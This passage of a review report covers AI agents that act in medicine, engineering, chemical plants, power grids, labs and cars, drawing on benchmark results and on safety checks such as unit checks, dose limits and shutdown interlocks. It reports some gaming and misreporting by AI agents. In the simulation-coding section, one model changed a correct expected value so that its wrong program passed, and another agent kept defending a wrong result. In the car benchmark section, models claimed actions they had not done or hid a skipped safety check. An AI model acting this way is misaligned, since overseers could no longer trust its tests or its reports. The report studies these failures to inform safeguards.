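Very little of the evidence above concerns agents of this kind. The NHS, kidney and nurse studies all scored written answers, and the model could not place orders in any of them. Even models that only give advice have rarely been tested in realistic conditions. Normand and colleagues cite a review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting.

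An agent that places orders could do better or worse than these systems. In 42 of the NHS patients, the model acted before gathering information it needed. An agent could search the notes, request a blood test or ask the doctor, and Normand and colleagues recommend giving such systems a way to do so. But an agent that recalculated an antibiotic dose every morning could change it from day to day for no medical reason, just as the chatbots gave different doses when an investigator repeated a question.

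The harm grades in the NHS study assume that nobody checks the advice, so they come closest to describing an agent that acts alone. About 14 of the 178 failures would have caused moderate or severe harm, which is roughly one for every 20 patients reviewed. The rate should be lower in an ordinary practice, where fewer patients are at high risk. It could be higher on a ward where the agent orders injections, because staff there would have less time to notice a mistake.

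## What is known about agents in engineering, laboratories and machines?

Most measurements of these agents come from simulations. In engineering calculation, language models often write simulations that run but solve a different problem from the one requested. In a simulated chemical plant, agents caused few shutdowns but often intervened unnecessarily. In-car assistants may handle an unclear request correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.

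The fields differ in what the agent commands and in what could still stop a wrong command.

| Field | What the agent reads | What it commands | Worst plausible error | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural calculation | Drawings, loads, supports, materials | A simulation program | A beam too weak for its real load | The engineer who signs the design, safety margins in design codes |
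| Chemical plant | Alarms, trends, target values | Target values, standby equipment | Overpressure and a toxic or flammable release | Ordinary controllers, limits on changes, interlocks |
| Power grid | Network data, loads, voltages | A power-flow program, sometimes equipment settings | A missed overload that leads to a blackout | Operators, relays that disconnect overloaded lines |
| Laboratory | A written protocol | Pipetting robots, heaters, robot arms | A fire or toxic release | Software limits, the technician who sets up the robot |
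| Car | Speech, vehicle state, maps | Lights, windows, navigation | A driver distracted or left with poor visibility | Rules in the car's software, the driver |

### Simulations that run and solve the wrong problem

Engineers often check a structure with the finite-element method, which divides it into many small pieces and calculates how each one moves and what forces it carries. According to *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025), someone first has to define the geometry, the material, the loads and the boundary conditions, such as whether a support lets the end of a beam turn. A program such as OpenSees or Ansys then does the calculation. It usually finishes even if an input is wrong, because it can still analyze a structure with the wrong load or support.

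In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave language models 220 simulation requests from seven areas of physics. For each request, a model had one attempt to write an input file for MOOSE, an open-source finite-element program. The researchers ran the files and compared the equations, coefficients and conditions in each with an expert's version. The table gives results for five of the models. The two GPT-6 models also wrote down their understanding of the request.

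| Model | Files that ran | Wrong problem | Passed every check | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 | 75 | 18 |

The first three models wrote 180 files that ran but encoded the wrong problem. Of these, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition. The researchers could compare results for 63 of the wrong files, and 56 of those gave a solution more than 1% off. The median error was nearly twice the size of the solution.

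These rates probably overstate how often a current agent would make such errors. The OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off, and the comparison also flags files that correctly use a different system of units. The models also could not run their files and revise them, although a run that finishes normally would not have exposed errors of this kind.

Song and colleagues then gave each model a list of the differences between its file and its own written understanding of the request. Three models produced worse files with this list than when asked to check their own work, because they changed correct code to match a misreading of the request. When the researchers corrected the written understanding, the list became more useful than the self-check. An automatic comparison can therefore carry an agent's misreading into its work if the agent supplies the reference.

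In this test, called MooseBench, the solver is sound, and errors come from the agent's inputs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested models on writing the finite-element program itself, so a mistake is a fault in the tool the agent has made. The 17 tasks included calculating how a plate bends and how a solid block vibrates. A program counted as correct if it matched a reference on every test input. The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts without running its code.

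Six other models also worked as agents that could run, test and revise their programs, and 249 of the 926 programs they submitted (27%) were wrong. Claude Opus 5, in the simpler of two harnesses, had a 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, but a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. An engineer who runs the agent once therefore needs another way to check whether its program is correct.

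The agents' checks missed these errors for several reasons, and many submissions had more than one. In 73.1% of the wrong submissions, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the program. In 12.0%, the agent explained away a discrepancy or changed the test, as when Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong result. Language models assigned these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

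In a smaller trial, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them without seeing the source code. The chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% and 79.4% when each model worked alone in a single pass. But the trial did not test either model alone with the ability to run code, so the gain may come partly from running code rather than from adding a second model.

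Agents score higher when they can adapt a known example. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested general coding agents on existing simulation programs. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 of 110 fluid-flow cases (96.4%), where a case counted as solved only if the velocity and pressure fields matched a reference. The cases came from the program's official tutorials, and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials it solved 80.9%. The best agents solved only five of 15 problems from another test, which asked for a single number within 10% of the right value.

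Scores also depend on how a test defines success. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on all four tests that only required the simulation to converge. On the fluid-flow cases, Shi and Zhang found that checking only whether a simulation ran could give a score about 20 percentage points higher than comparing the numbers.

The size of an error can determine whether anyone notices it. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a simulation that should use a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond only slows it down, and a step of 10 crashes it immediately, but with a step of 3 it finishes and gives corrupted results. Asking the agent about a suspicious result may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes an agent that defended a wrong result with sophisticated physical arguments and answered further questions only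 with more justification.

Similar failures occur in factory planning. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, had a frontier agent build simulations of machines and production lines. It produced a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts, taking about two minutes each time. The other 15 failed silently, and only a comparison with reference models revealed all of them. When an agent rebuilt a welding-workshop model that experts had published, comparing the two exposed a similar error in the original.

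### A load in the wrong unit

*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) reports reliability above 99% for simple beams. It also describes two typical errors: wrong supports for beams held at one end, and wrong loads when several act together. An invented example shows why the load errors are hard to notice.

A steel beam 200 mm deep spans 6 m between two simple supports. It carries a floor load of 5 kN/m and a 20 kN machine at its middle. The solver works in newtons and millimetres. The floor load needs no conversion, because 5 kN/m equals 5 N/mm, but the machine's 20 kN should become 20,000 N. The agent copies both numbers unchanged, so it enters the machine's weight as 20 N.

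The highest bending stress is

stress = (*wL*²/8 + *PL*/4) / *W*,

where *w* is the floor load, *L* the span, *P* the machine's weight and *W* a property of the beam's cross-section, here 194,300 mm³. The correct inputs give 52.5 million / 194,300, or 270 MPa. The agent's inputs give 116 MPa. Suppose the steel yields at 235 MPa and the beam may sag by 1/250 of its span, or 24 mm.

| Output | Correct load | Machine entered as 20 N | Does it reveal the error? |
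|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stress | 270 MPa | 116 MPa | No, it is below the limit |
| Deflection | 43 mm | 21 mm | No, it is below the limit |
| Sum of the support forces | 50,000 N | 30,020 N | Yes, if someone compares it with the 50 kN on the drawing |
| Support forces minus loads entered | 0 | 0 | No |
| Stress from the machine alone | 154 MPa | 0.15 MPa | Yes, it is absurd for a two-tonne machine |
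| Error messages | None | None | No |

The agent would approve a beam that bends permanently under its real load. The solver's force balance would not reveal the error, because the support forces match whatever load the agent entered. If the machine were the only load, the support forces would add up to 20, which a careless reader could take as agreement with the 20 kN on the drawing. An engineer would probably question a deflection of 0.02 mm, but an automatic test that checks only whether the deflection is below 24 mm would pass it.

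In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), an agent increased the load on a metal bracket by half and confirmed that stress and deflection also rose by exactly half. The wrong beam model would also pass this test, so scaling the load doesn't reveal that error either.

Adding up the support forces does not reveal a wrongly modelled support, so that error needs a different check. If the agent treats the beam's ends as rigidly fixed, the highest calculated stress falls from 270 to 154 MPa, but the support forces still add up to the correct 50,000 N. In the bracket study, assuming a stiffer support cut the calculated peak stress by 52%, although that peak was partly an artefact of the model.

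### Chemical plants

Automatic controllers in a chemical plant hold each flow, level and temperature at a target value, called a setpoint. Operators step in when a pump fails or the raw material changes, and researchers have begun to test agents in that role. A setpoint can be wrong even when it is within its permitted range. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at its maximum.

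*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard test case. The models could change setpoints, switch on prepared control loops or start approved procedures, but could not move valves directly. A program rejected changes outside set limits and simulated the effect of most proposed actions over the next six hours. Each of the four configurations supervised 39 runs of 48 simulated hours.

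With its advanced control loops off and no supervisor, the plant shut down in 15 of 39 runs. The agents had 3 shutdowns in 156 runs. Conventional control with all its loops on did better still, with no shutdowns in 39 runs and an average output of 1,123 m³, compared with 987–1,058 m³ for the agents. The agents intervened in 40 of the 60 runs in which the right decision was to leave the plant alone. Only one of those interventions caused a shutdown, but the conventional system made no needless interventions.

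In all three shutdowns, the liquid in one vessel rose too high or fell too low. In the first, one model misdiagnosed an imbalance in the raw material as a sticking valve. In another, GLM-5.2 drained the vessel by taking five actions against a disturbance that would have settled by itself. In the third, the same model diagnosed the problem correctly, then changed its diagnosis to a fault that did not exist. Every action had passed the automatic check, which examined each action separately and so missed harm that built up over several. The simulator was also given the exact state of the plant and the exact disturbance, so a real plant would probably be harder.

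Performance also depended on how the plant's data was summarized for the model. At first, the summary listed the requested and measured product grades separately. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 did nothing in any of its three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the difference between the two grades to the summary, the model acted every time and the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

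*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares ways of checking an agent's actions before they take effect. The simulated plant makes acetone and has 11 interlocks that the agent cannot bypass. Without an agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios stopped the plant. With checks on their actions, three small models (GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B) reduced this to between 5 and 8. In four scenarios with a loss of cooling, none of the single actions evaluated could have prevented a stop, so 5 is close to the best possible result for an agent that takes one such action.

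A fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops when no check was used, 7 when fixed rules tested each action's evidence and permissions, and 15 when the model judged its own proposals in a second call. A poor judge can therefore be worse than having no judge, at least with a model this small.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that has also worked on real equipment, an industrial air-drying system. The agent can change setpoints only through a single program, which limits each value, the size of each step and the total change over time. The program then reads the setpoint back from the equipment to check that it matches the one sent. This check does not detect a wrong setpoint that is within the limits.

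### Power grids

An agent for power-grid studies reads a model of the network, changes loads, settings or connections, and inspects the resulting voltages and power flows. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one such agent, PFAgent, in which the language model interprets the request and a conventional solver does the calculation. Using a solver removes most arithmetic errors, but its inputs can still be wrong.

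If the agent misreads a factory's demand of 5 MW as 5 kW, the solver still finishes normally. It may report no overloaded lines, and supply and demand balance, because it uses the demand that the agent entered.

Some designs are meant to keep agents from misreading results. *Grid-Orch* (2026) attaches units to every value its tools return. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) gives the model only an index of the results, so the agent has to look up each value, and an engineer can trace it to a line of the solver's output. Neither measure corrects an input that the agent misread at the start, such as a factory's power demand.

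Grid planners also need to know which failures the network can survive. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests whether agents can find dangerous pairs of failures in a standard network with 39 connection points. The network's 46 lines and transformers form 1,035 possible pairs, and the agent has a limited number of solver runs. A hidden engineering check then tests its claims. In a pilot, the test separated unsupported answers from findings backed by solver runs, and showed that agents differed in whether they stopped searching too early. An agent that stops early can miss a dangerous pair and call the grid safe, even if all its calculations are correct. The pilot covers studies of a simulated grid, so it provides little evidence about agents that operate switches.

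### Laboratory robots

An agent in a laboratory turns a written protocol into commands for pipetting robots, heaters and other instruments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard. According to *AEGIS* (2026), a pipetting robot executes whatever protocol it receives, and a run can fail silently in two ways. The protocol can be valid code but wrong for the experiment, for example if it specifies ten times the intended volume and the tube can hold that much. The robot can also fail physically without any trace in its log.

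*LabApprentice* (2026) cites a study in which agents could call the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9% of 607 protocols executable. This rate doesn't measure danger, because an executable protocol can still heat the wrong solvent, while one that the equipment cannot run may simply stop.

Severity scales for laboratory failures also need care. *LabRobFail* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise robots' mistakes, uses "fatal" to mean that equipment was damaged. It puts spills in a lower category, although spilled acid could do far more harm than a broken gripper.

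Some laboratories limit what an agent can start. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a real chemistry robot that does not run until a technician has completed its setup. The system also checks units and limits, and in a trial mode it runs only simulations.

### In-car assistants and other robots

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests voice assistants that can control a car's lights, windows, climate and navigation, but not its steering or brakes. Agents get 58 tools and must follow 19 rules, such as never using high beams and fog lights together. A language model plays the driver. A wrong action counts as a failure even if the agent later corrects it, because an unexpected movement can distract a driver.

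There were 100 ordinary tasks, 90 impossible ones and 50 ambiguous ones. The researchers made a task impossible by removing a tool, one of its settings or part of its output, and the agent had to say that it could not do what the driver asked. In the ambiguous tasks, the agent had to look for missing information, such as the driver's usual preference, and ask only if it could not find the answer. The table shows how GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the best overall score, did over three attempts at each task.

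| Task | Model | Passed all three | Passed one or two | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Ordinary | GPT-5 | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Impossible | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Impossible | GPT-5 | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| Ambiguous | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Ambiguous | GPT-5 | 36% | 32% | 32% |

None of the 12 model configurations passed more than half of the ambiguous tasks on all three attempts. About 90% of the GPT-5 failures that the researchers analysed on these tasks came from acting before it had gathered the information it needed. Not all failures on these tasks would endanger anyone, since asking the driver an unnecessary question also counts as a failure.

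In about 40% of the analysed failures on the impossible tasks, GPT-4.1 claimed to have done something it could not do. GPT-5 more often left out that a step had failed. For example, the rules require a weather check before the sunroof opens, and GPT-5 sometimes concealed that it could not make the check. When the weather tool was working, GPT-5 made the check in some attempts and skipped it in others.

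Errors by the simulated driver make the agents look somewhat less consistent than they are. These errors lowered the share of tasks that GPT-5 passed on all five attempts by 6 to 9 percentage points. The models tested are also older than current ones. Kirmayr and colleagues deliberately left the agent responsible for following the rules, but they expect a production car to have separate software that checks safety-critical actions.

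*LabApprentice* cites a small result on robots that handle objects. An agent succeeded in 7 of 9 trials when it kept lessons from earlier runs of a real robot, but in only 3 without them. Nine trials are far too few to estimate how often such a robot would do something dangerous.

### More checks than in medicine, but sometimes less time

Engineers have checks that medicine mostly lacks. The forces on a beam must balance, the material that enters a plant must leave it or accumulate, and design codes limit stress and deflection. Engineers can also try an action in a simulator first, whereas hospitals have no model of an individual patient that is as exact. These advantages depend on someone comparing the result with the original drawing or request. In the beam example, the force balance detects the error only if it is checked against the drawing's 50 kN instead of the agent's input.

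The time available to check an agent's action varies more here than it does between most prescriptions. A structural design can usually wait days for a reviewer. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the failure of one pump leads to a shutdown in about seven minutes if nobody intervenes, while the slowest fault takes about three hours. GPT-5 averaged 22.7 seconds per call in CAR-bench, and a task can need several calls. That leaves an operator a few minutes to approve starting a standby pump, but it is far too slow for stopping a moving robot arm, which requires a mechanism that works without the model.

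## Which automatic checks stop a wrong number before it takes effect?

Ordinary code can stop most of the errors in the kidney example, but only if it receives each number with its unit, date and source passage. A weight of 106 lb mislabelled as 106 kg passes checks on both unit and size, and can be caught only by checking the original record or weighing the patient again. Safeguards outside the agent, such as the dose limits in an infusion pump, are good at catching tenfold errors but often miss twofold ones. None of these checks shows whether the formula suits the patient.

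### Units that travel with the number

The kidney calculator described earlier accepts three bare numbers. A safer one would require a short form for each input. For a weight, the agent would enter 106, "lb", the date of the weighing and the line of the record it read. Engineers can do the same for simulations. The software in *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) stores each constant with its unit, so it treats 1,000 mV and 1 V as the same voltage.

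A dimensional check then breaks each unit down into basic kinds of quantity, such as mass, length and time, and compares the result with what the calculation needs. In a mechanics example from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), a program can subtract mass times acceleration from a force because both are in newtons. If the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, the units no longer match and the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

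In the kidney example, this check stops a creatinine of 124 µmol/L, because that unit measures the number of molecules per volume and the formula uses mass per volume. A general units program cannot convert between the two without the mass of a creatinine molecule, so the calculator's developers have to supply the factor (1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L). The check also helps with two errors described earlier. It rejects 300 mg per day in a field for a single dose, provided "per day" stays attached to the number, and it rejects a beam load of 5 kN/m in a field for a total load in kN.

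Pounds and kilograms both measure mass, however, so the code must compare the units themselves as well as their kind. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a small programming language in which a program cannot add metres to feet until the programmer asks for a conversion. The calculator can likewise convert the man's weight. If the weight is labelled "lb", it multiplies by a fixed factor to get 48 kg and returns 25 mL/min. If the agent has written "106 kg", the calculator has nothing to convert and returns 56 mL/min.

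Fixed code converts units the same way every time, but its conversion factors can be wrong. Allen cites a detector that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems, and a weather model that converted grams to micrograms by dividing by a million instead of multiplying. Allen's own program looks for contradictions between factors. If a yard is 3 feet and a foot is 0.3048 m, a yard must be 0.9144 m, so the program rejects a list that also gives a yard as 0.9 m. The program would miss a wrong factor that contradicts nothing else on the list.

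*BioDimBench* measures how many invalid solutions a test misses when it ignores units. It treats a wrong unit as a type error, the kind of mistake a programming language reports when a program uses text where it needs a number. The benchmark has 500 generated problems on doses, dilutions and similar calculations, with 3,000 candidate solutions, many deliberately corrupted. A program that compared only the final number with the answer key caught 60% of the invalid solutions, while one that compared both the number and the unit caught all of them. The perfect score is little evidence of how the check would perform in live use, because both programs had an answer key and a hospital would have no correct answer to compare with.

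Checking units in running text is harder. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) describes UnitGraph Verifier, a program that uses no language model and compares a summary with the sentence it summarises. It extracts each number and unit, then reports a unit error if the dimensions differ and a scale error if the values differ by a factor of ten or more. It is designed to flag 124 µmol/L copied as 124 mg/dL, or 2 mg copied as 20 mg. The pound error would not count as a scale error because it is only a factor of 2.2.

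On 1,500 test items, the verifier agreed with the reference label only 53.1% of the time. It also raised many false alarms, accepting only 48.1% of summaries that correctly restated a quantity in another unit, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. On a combined score from 0 to 1, it scored 0.537 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.973, although the comparison may favour Claude because language models also supplied the reference labels. Converting units is easy for a program, so the verifier's errors probably come from finding the quantities in the text and pairing them up. A form with separate fields for number and unit avoids that step.

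### Limits on plausible values

A range check compares each value with a lower and an upper limit. If the kidney calculator accepts only weights from 40 to 160 kg, creatinine from 0.3 to 15 mg/dL and clearances from 5 to 150 mL/min, it stops the clearance of 0.3 mL/min but not the one of 56. It also stops the weights of 21.8 and 234 kg, which a check on the result alone would miss because the clearances they lead to, 11 and 123 mL/min, are within the limits.

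Real limits usually have to be wider than this. *Using a computerized provider order entry system*, which describes prescribing software for a children's hospital, reports that alerts for mix-ups between pounds and kilograms were hard to set because some patients were extremely light from chronic disease and others were obese. If the kidney calculator accepted anything from 20 to 300 kg, both 21.8 and 234 would pass, but the worst entries would still be stopped. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance* found women's weights from 1.8 to 477 kg in Canadian primary-care records. The oddest entries may have come from errors such as dropping a digit (10 for 100) or typing a height into the weight field.

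A patient's own earlier values allow much tighter limits. If the man weighed 47, 49 and 48 kg at his last three visits, a program can flag 106 kg at once. *Automated data cleaning of paediatric anthropometric data from longitudinal electronic health records* describes such comparisons for children at a hospital in Southampton. About 0.2% of weights and 3% of heights were wrong, and many of the height errors showed up because a child seemed to have shrunk. A real, large change in weight would also trigger the alarm, so the sensible response is to weigh the patient again.

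### A link to the source, and a stop when there is none

If the agent must cite a passage for each value, code can check that the passage exists in this patient's record, that it contains the same number and unit, and that no newer entry replaces it. An invented weight of 70 kg fails because no passage supports it, and last year's creatinine of 0.9 fails because its passage is out of date.

The link proves only that the agent copied the entry correctly. If the record is wrong, as about one weight in 500 was in Southampton, the copy is wrong too. If software dropped the unit when converting the page to text, the passage contains only the number 106, and the code cannot determine whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms.

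The link also lets the program stop when a value is missing. The form should accept "not in the record" as an answer, so that the agent does not need to invent a value. The program then requests the value instead of calculating. It does the same when a number has no linked passage.

### Reading twice and calculating twice

In a second extraction, another reader fills in the same form without seeing the first answers, and code compares the two. If both readers get 97.47% of inputs right, like the small model that Zhong and colleagues trained, and err independently, the code would flag about 5% of inputs, and both readers would be wrong on only about 6 inputs in 10,000. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because two readers who see 106 without a unit may both write "kg".

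Readers also disagree more where the text needs interpreting. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 and a human reviewer separately extracted 120 items from five research papers. They agreed on 95% of items such as authors, year and country, but on only 60% of items about what each study did and found. In 13 of the 21 disagreements, the model had put something in the wrong category, and in two it had made something up. Patient notes may give different rates, but a hospital should expect more queries about a patient's history than about their weight.

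Recalculation checks a calculator by giving the same inputs to a second one, written by other people, and comparing the results. This would expose the bug that turns 25 into 56, but not a misread input, because both calculators would use the same wrong value. The second check can also be a physical measurement. *Development and validation of an intelligent weight verification management system* describes a check on infusion bags for newborns. A program adds up the expected weight of the ingredients and the empty container, and staff weigh the finished bag. The bag passes if its weight is between 1% below and 5% above the expected weight. The check is weakest for ingredients used in tiny amounts. In a bag that should weigh 100 g, adding ten times the intended 0.2 mL of an ingredient increases the weight by about 1.8 g, which is within the limit.

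If the second method is a different formula, comparing the two results can favour a wrong number over the correct one. CKD-EPI, a newer kidney formula that ignores weight, gives this man about 49 mL/min, scaled to a body of standard size, which is closer to the wrong 56 than to the correct 25.

### The kidney errors, check by check

The table applies each check to the errors from the kidney example, using the narrower limits above. It assumes the record shows the unit and contains earlier weights, except where the agent found no weight. A dash means no error is left to find.

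| What the agent or tool does (result in mL/min) | Units and conversion | Range | Source link | Earlier values | Second reading | Recalculation | Missing-value stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on 106 lb as 106 lb (25) | Converts it | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Labels 106 lb as kilograms (56) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Labels 124 µmol/L as mg/dL (0.3) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
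| Labels 48 kg as pounds (11) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Multiplies pounds by 2.2 (123) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Uses last year's creatinine (39) | No | No | Yes, by its date | No | Probably | No | No |
| Invents a weight of 70 kg (37) | No | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | No | No |
| Leaves the weight blank (none) | No | No | No | No | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Calculator has a bug (56) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
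| Reads everything correctly, but the man is on dialysis (25) | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The source link stops the most errors here, because most of them are differences between the record and the form. But it depends on the record showing the unit. If the record showed only "106", only a comparison with the man's earlier weights would reliably catch the pound error. If this were also his first visit, somebody would have to weigh him.

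*MedCalc-Pro* tested a set of such checks together. After an agent extracts the inputs, the paper's framework checks that all of them are present, have the right type and unit, and are among the permitted values. It then compares them with the patient's notes. If a check fails, the agent has to extract the inputs again. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b with and without this whole stage.

| Measure | With the checks | Without |
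|---|---|---|
| Inputs correct, one calculator feeding another | 88.48% | 68.78% |
| Final score correct, one calculator feeding another | 75.80% | 64.50% |
| Score correct, several separate calculators | 59.53% | 53.36% |

The gain in correct inputs is large, but only 62 cases had one calculator feeding another, so the difference in final scores amounts to seven patients. The researchers removed all the checks at once, so it is unclear whether the unit test or the comparison with the notes produced most of the gain. In the cases with a single calculator, the full system still made 468 errors in values, 386 in choosing among permitted categories and 75 in unit conversion. A wrong value of the right type and unit passes every test except the comparison with the notes. The benchmark also doesn't let the agent ask for missing information, so it doesn't show how well stopping when a value is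 missing would work.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

All the checks so far depend on the agent's own form, but an interlock blocks an unsafe action whatever the agent requests. The most familiar example in hospitals is the "smart" infusion pump, which stores dose limits for each drug in its library. *Procurement, usability and adoption of 'smart' infusion pumps* (2021), a report by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, distinguishes soft limits, which produce a warning the user can override, from hard limits, which force the user to enter a different value. Only hard limits are interlocks in the full sense, because the user cannot override them.

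Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues tested such limits by fault injection before a newborn intensive care unit in Helsinki adopted them (*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, 2022). They programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, with correct rates and with deliberate errors.

| Programmed rate | Test cases | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times too high | 32 | 32 |
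| Two or five times too high | 64 | 38 |
| Rate meant for another drug | 98 | 24 |

The limits missed the smaller errors because they have to allow for the highest dose any baby might need. For dopamine, which supports blood pressure, doctors usually order 2 to 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and the limit was 16.5. A baby who should get 2 could therefore get 16, eight times the ordered dose, without an alert. A limit tied to each baby's order would be much tighter, but the pump would need to receive that order from a source other than the agent.

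Staff also override most warnings. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions that used the drug library, and users overrode 96.4% of the alerts they were allowed to override. Hard limits produced 2.5 alerts per 100 infusions but accounted for 68% of the occasions when someone changed the settings, partly because users can't override them. The data don't show how many of the original settings would have hurt a patient.

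Replacing some soft limits with hard ones may help. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* reports that the alert rate fell from 4.7% to 4.0% after five hospitals added hard upper limits for drugs that raise blood pressure. A larger share of the remaining alerts prevented an error.

Evidence that the pumps protect patients is mixed. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, cites one study that found 80% fewer infusion errors. But *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005), which switched the software on and off during 744 heart-surgery admissions, found no measurable benefit. There were 2.41 serious errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the software on and 2.03 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff bypassed the drug library in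 a quarter of cases, which probably explains part of the result.

Another explanation is that the limits address few of the errors that cause harm. In *Programmable Infusion Pumps in ICUs*, Nuckols, Bower and colleagues (2008) examined 100 cases of preventable harm from intravenous drugs and found that only 4 involved an error the pumps' safety features could detect. Failures to monitor the patient or to respond to a problem were far more common. A larger share of an agent's errors might be in units and decimal places, which would make the limits more useful.

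Linking the pump directly to the patient's record means that a nurse no longer has to type the rate. IVTeam's *smart iv pumps and dose error reduction* summarises a study by Skog and colleagues in which linking pumps this way reduced administration errors by 16%. Sanchez-Piedra's team reviewed five studies of linked pumps and rated all of them at serious risk of bias because none had a control group. If an agent enters a wrong order, the link also sends that order straight to the pump.

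A limit is not an independent check on a dose if both rely on the same wrong input. HSSIB investigated three overdoses of fentanyl, a strong painkiller, that the pump's limits did not stop. In one, a doctor meant to give 25 micrograms and the patient received about 600. Someone had entered the wrong concentration when loading the syringe, so the pump calculated the wrong volume for a dose that was within its limits. Staff noticed quickly, and none of the three patients suffered serious harm. A wrong weight has the same effect. If an agent enters the man's weight as 106 kg, the pump applies the limits for that weight, and a dose 2.2 times too large can pass.

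A hospital that connects an agent to a pump should therefore have the pump take the weight and concentration from sources other than the agent, such as a scale and the barcode on the syringe. It should also prevent the agent from overriding soft limits or running the pump outside the drug library, because the agent could otherwise dismiss a warning as easily as a busy nurse does.

### Shutdown systems in plants

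Chemical plants separate the interlock from the controller more strictly. A safety shutdown system has its own sensors, simple logic and valves. Suppose a reactor must stay below 10 bar. Three separate gauges measure the pressure, and if at least two read above the limit, the system cuts the feed and opens a relief line, regardless of the agent's chosen setpoint or its interpretation of the pressure. Designers usually choose valves that move to the safe position when they lose power.

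International standards grade automatic shutdown systems by how often they fail when needed. One graded SIL 2 fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. The agent affects the accident rate by changing how often the plant needs the shutdown system. If the system fails once in 500 demands and the plant needs it once in ten years, an accident follows about once in 5,000 years. If the agent's mistakes mean the plant needs it ten times a year, an accident follows about once in 50 years.

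Identical copies of a program give less protection than they seem to, because they have the same bugs and fail together. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system of agents for engineering and operations, describes this as the main concern about shared failures in digital controls at nuclear plants. The established defence is to build the copies to different designs. The same applies to agents, since three copies of one language model may misread the same gauge in the same way.

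### A simple controller that takes over

Stopping can be dangerous, because an aircraft cannot halt in flight and switching off a pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure can kill the patient. The Simplex architecture keeps a simpler controller ready for such cases. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. The agent or another learned program can be the first part, and engineers then need to verify only the other two.

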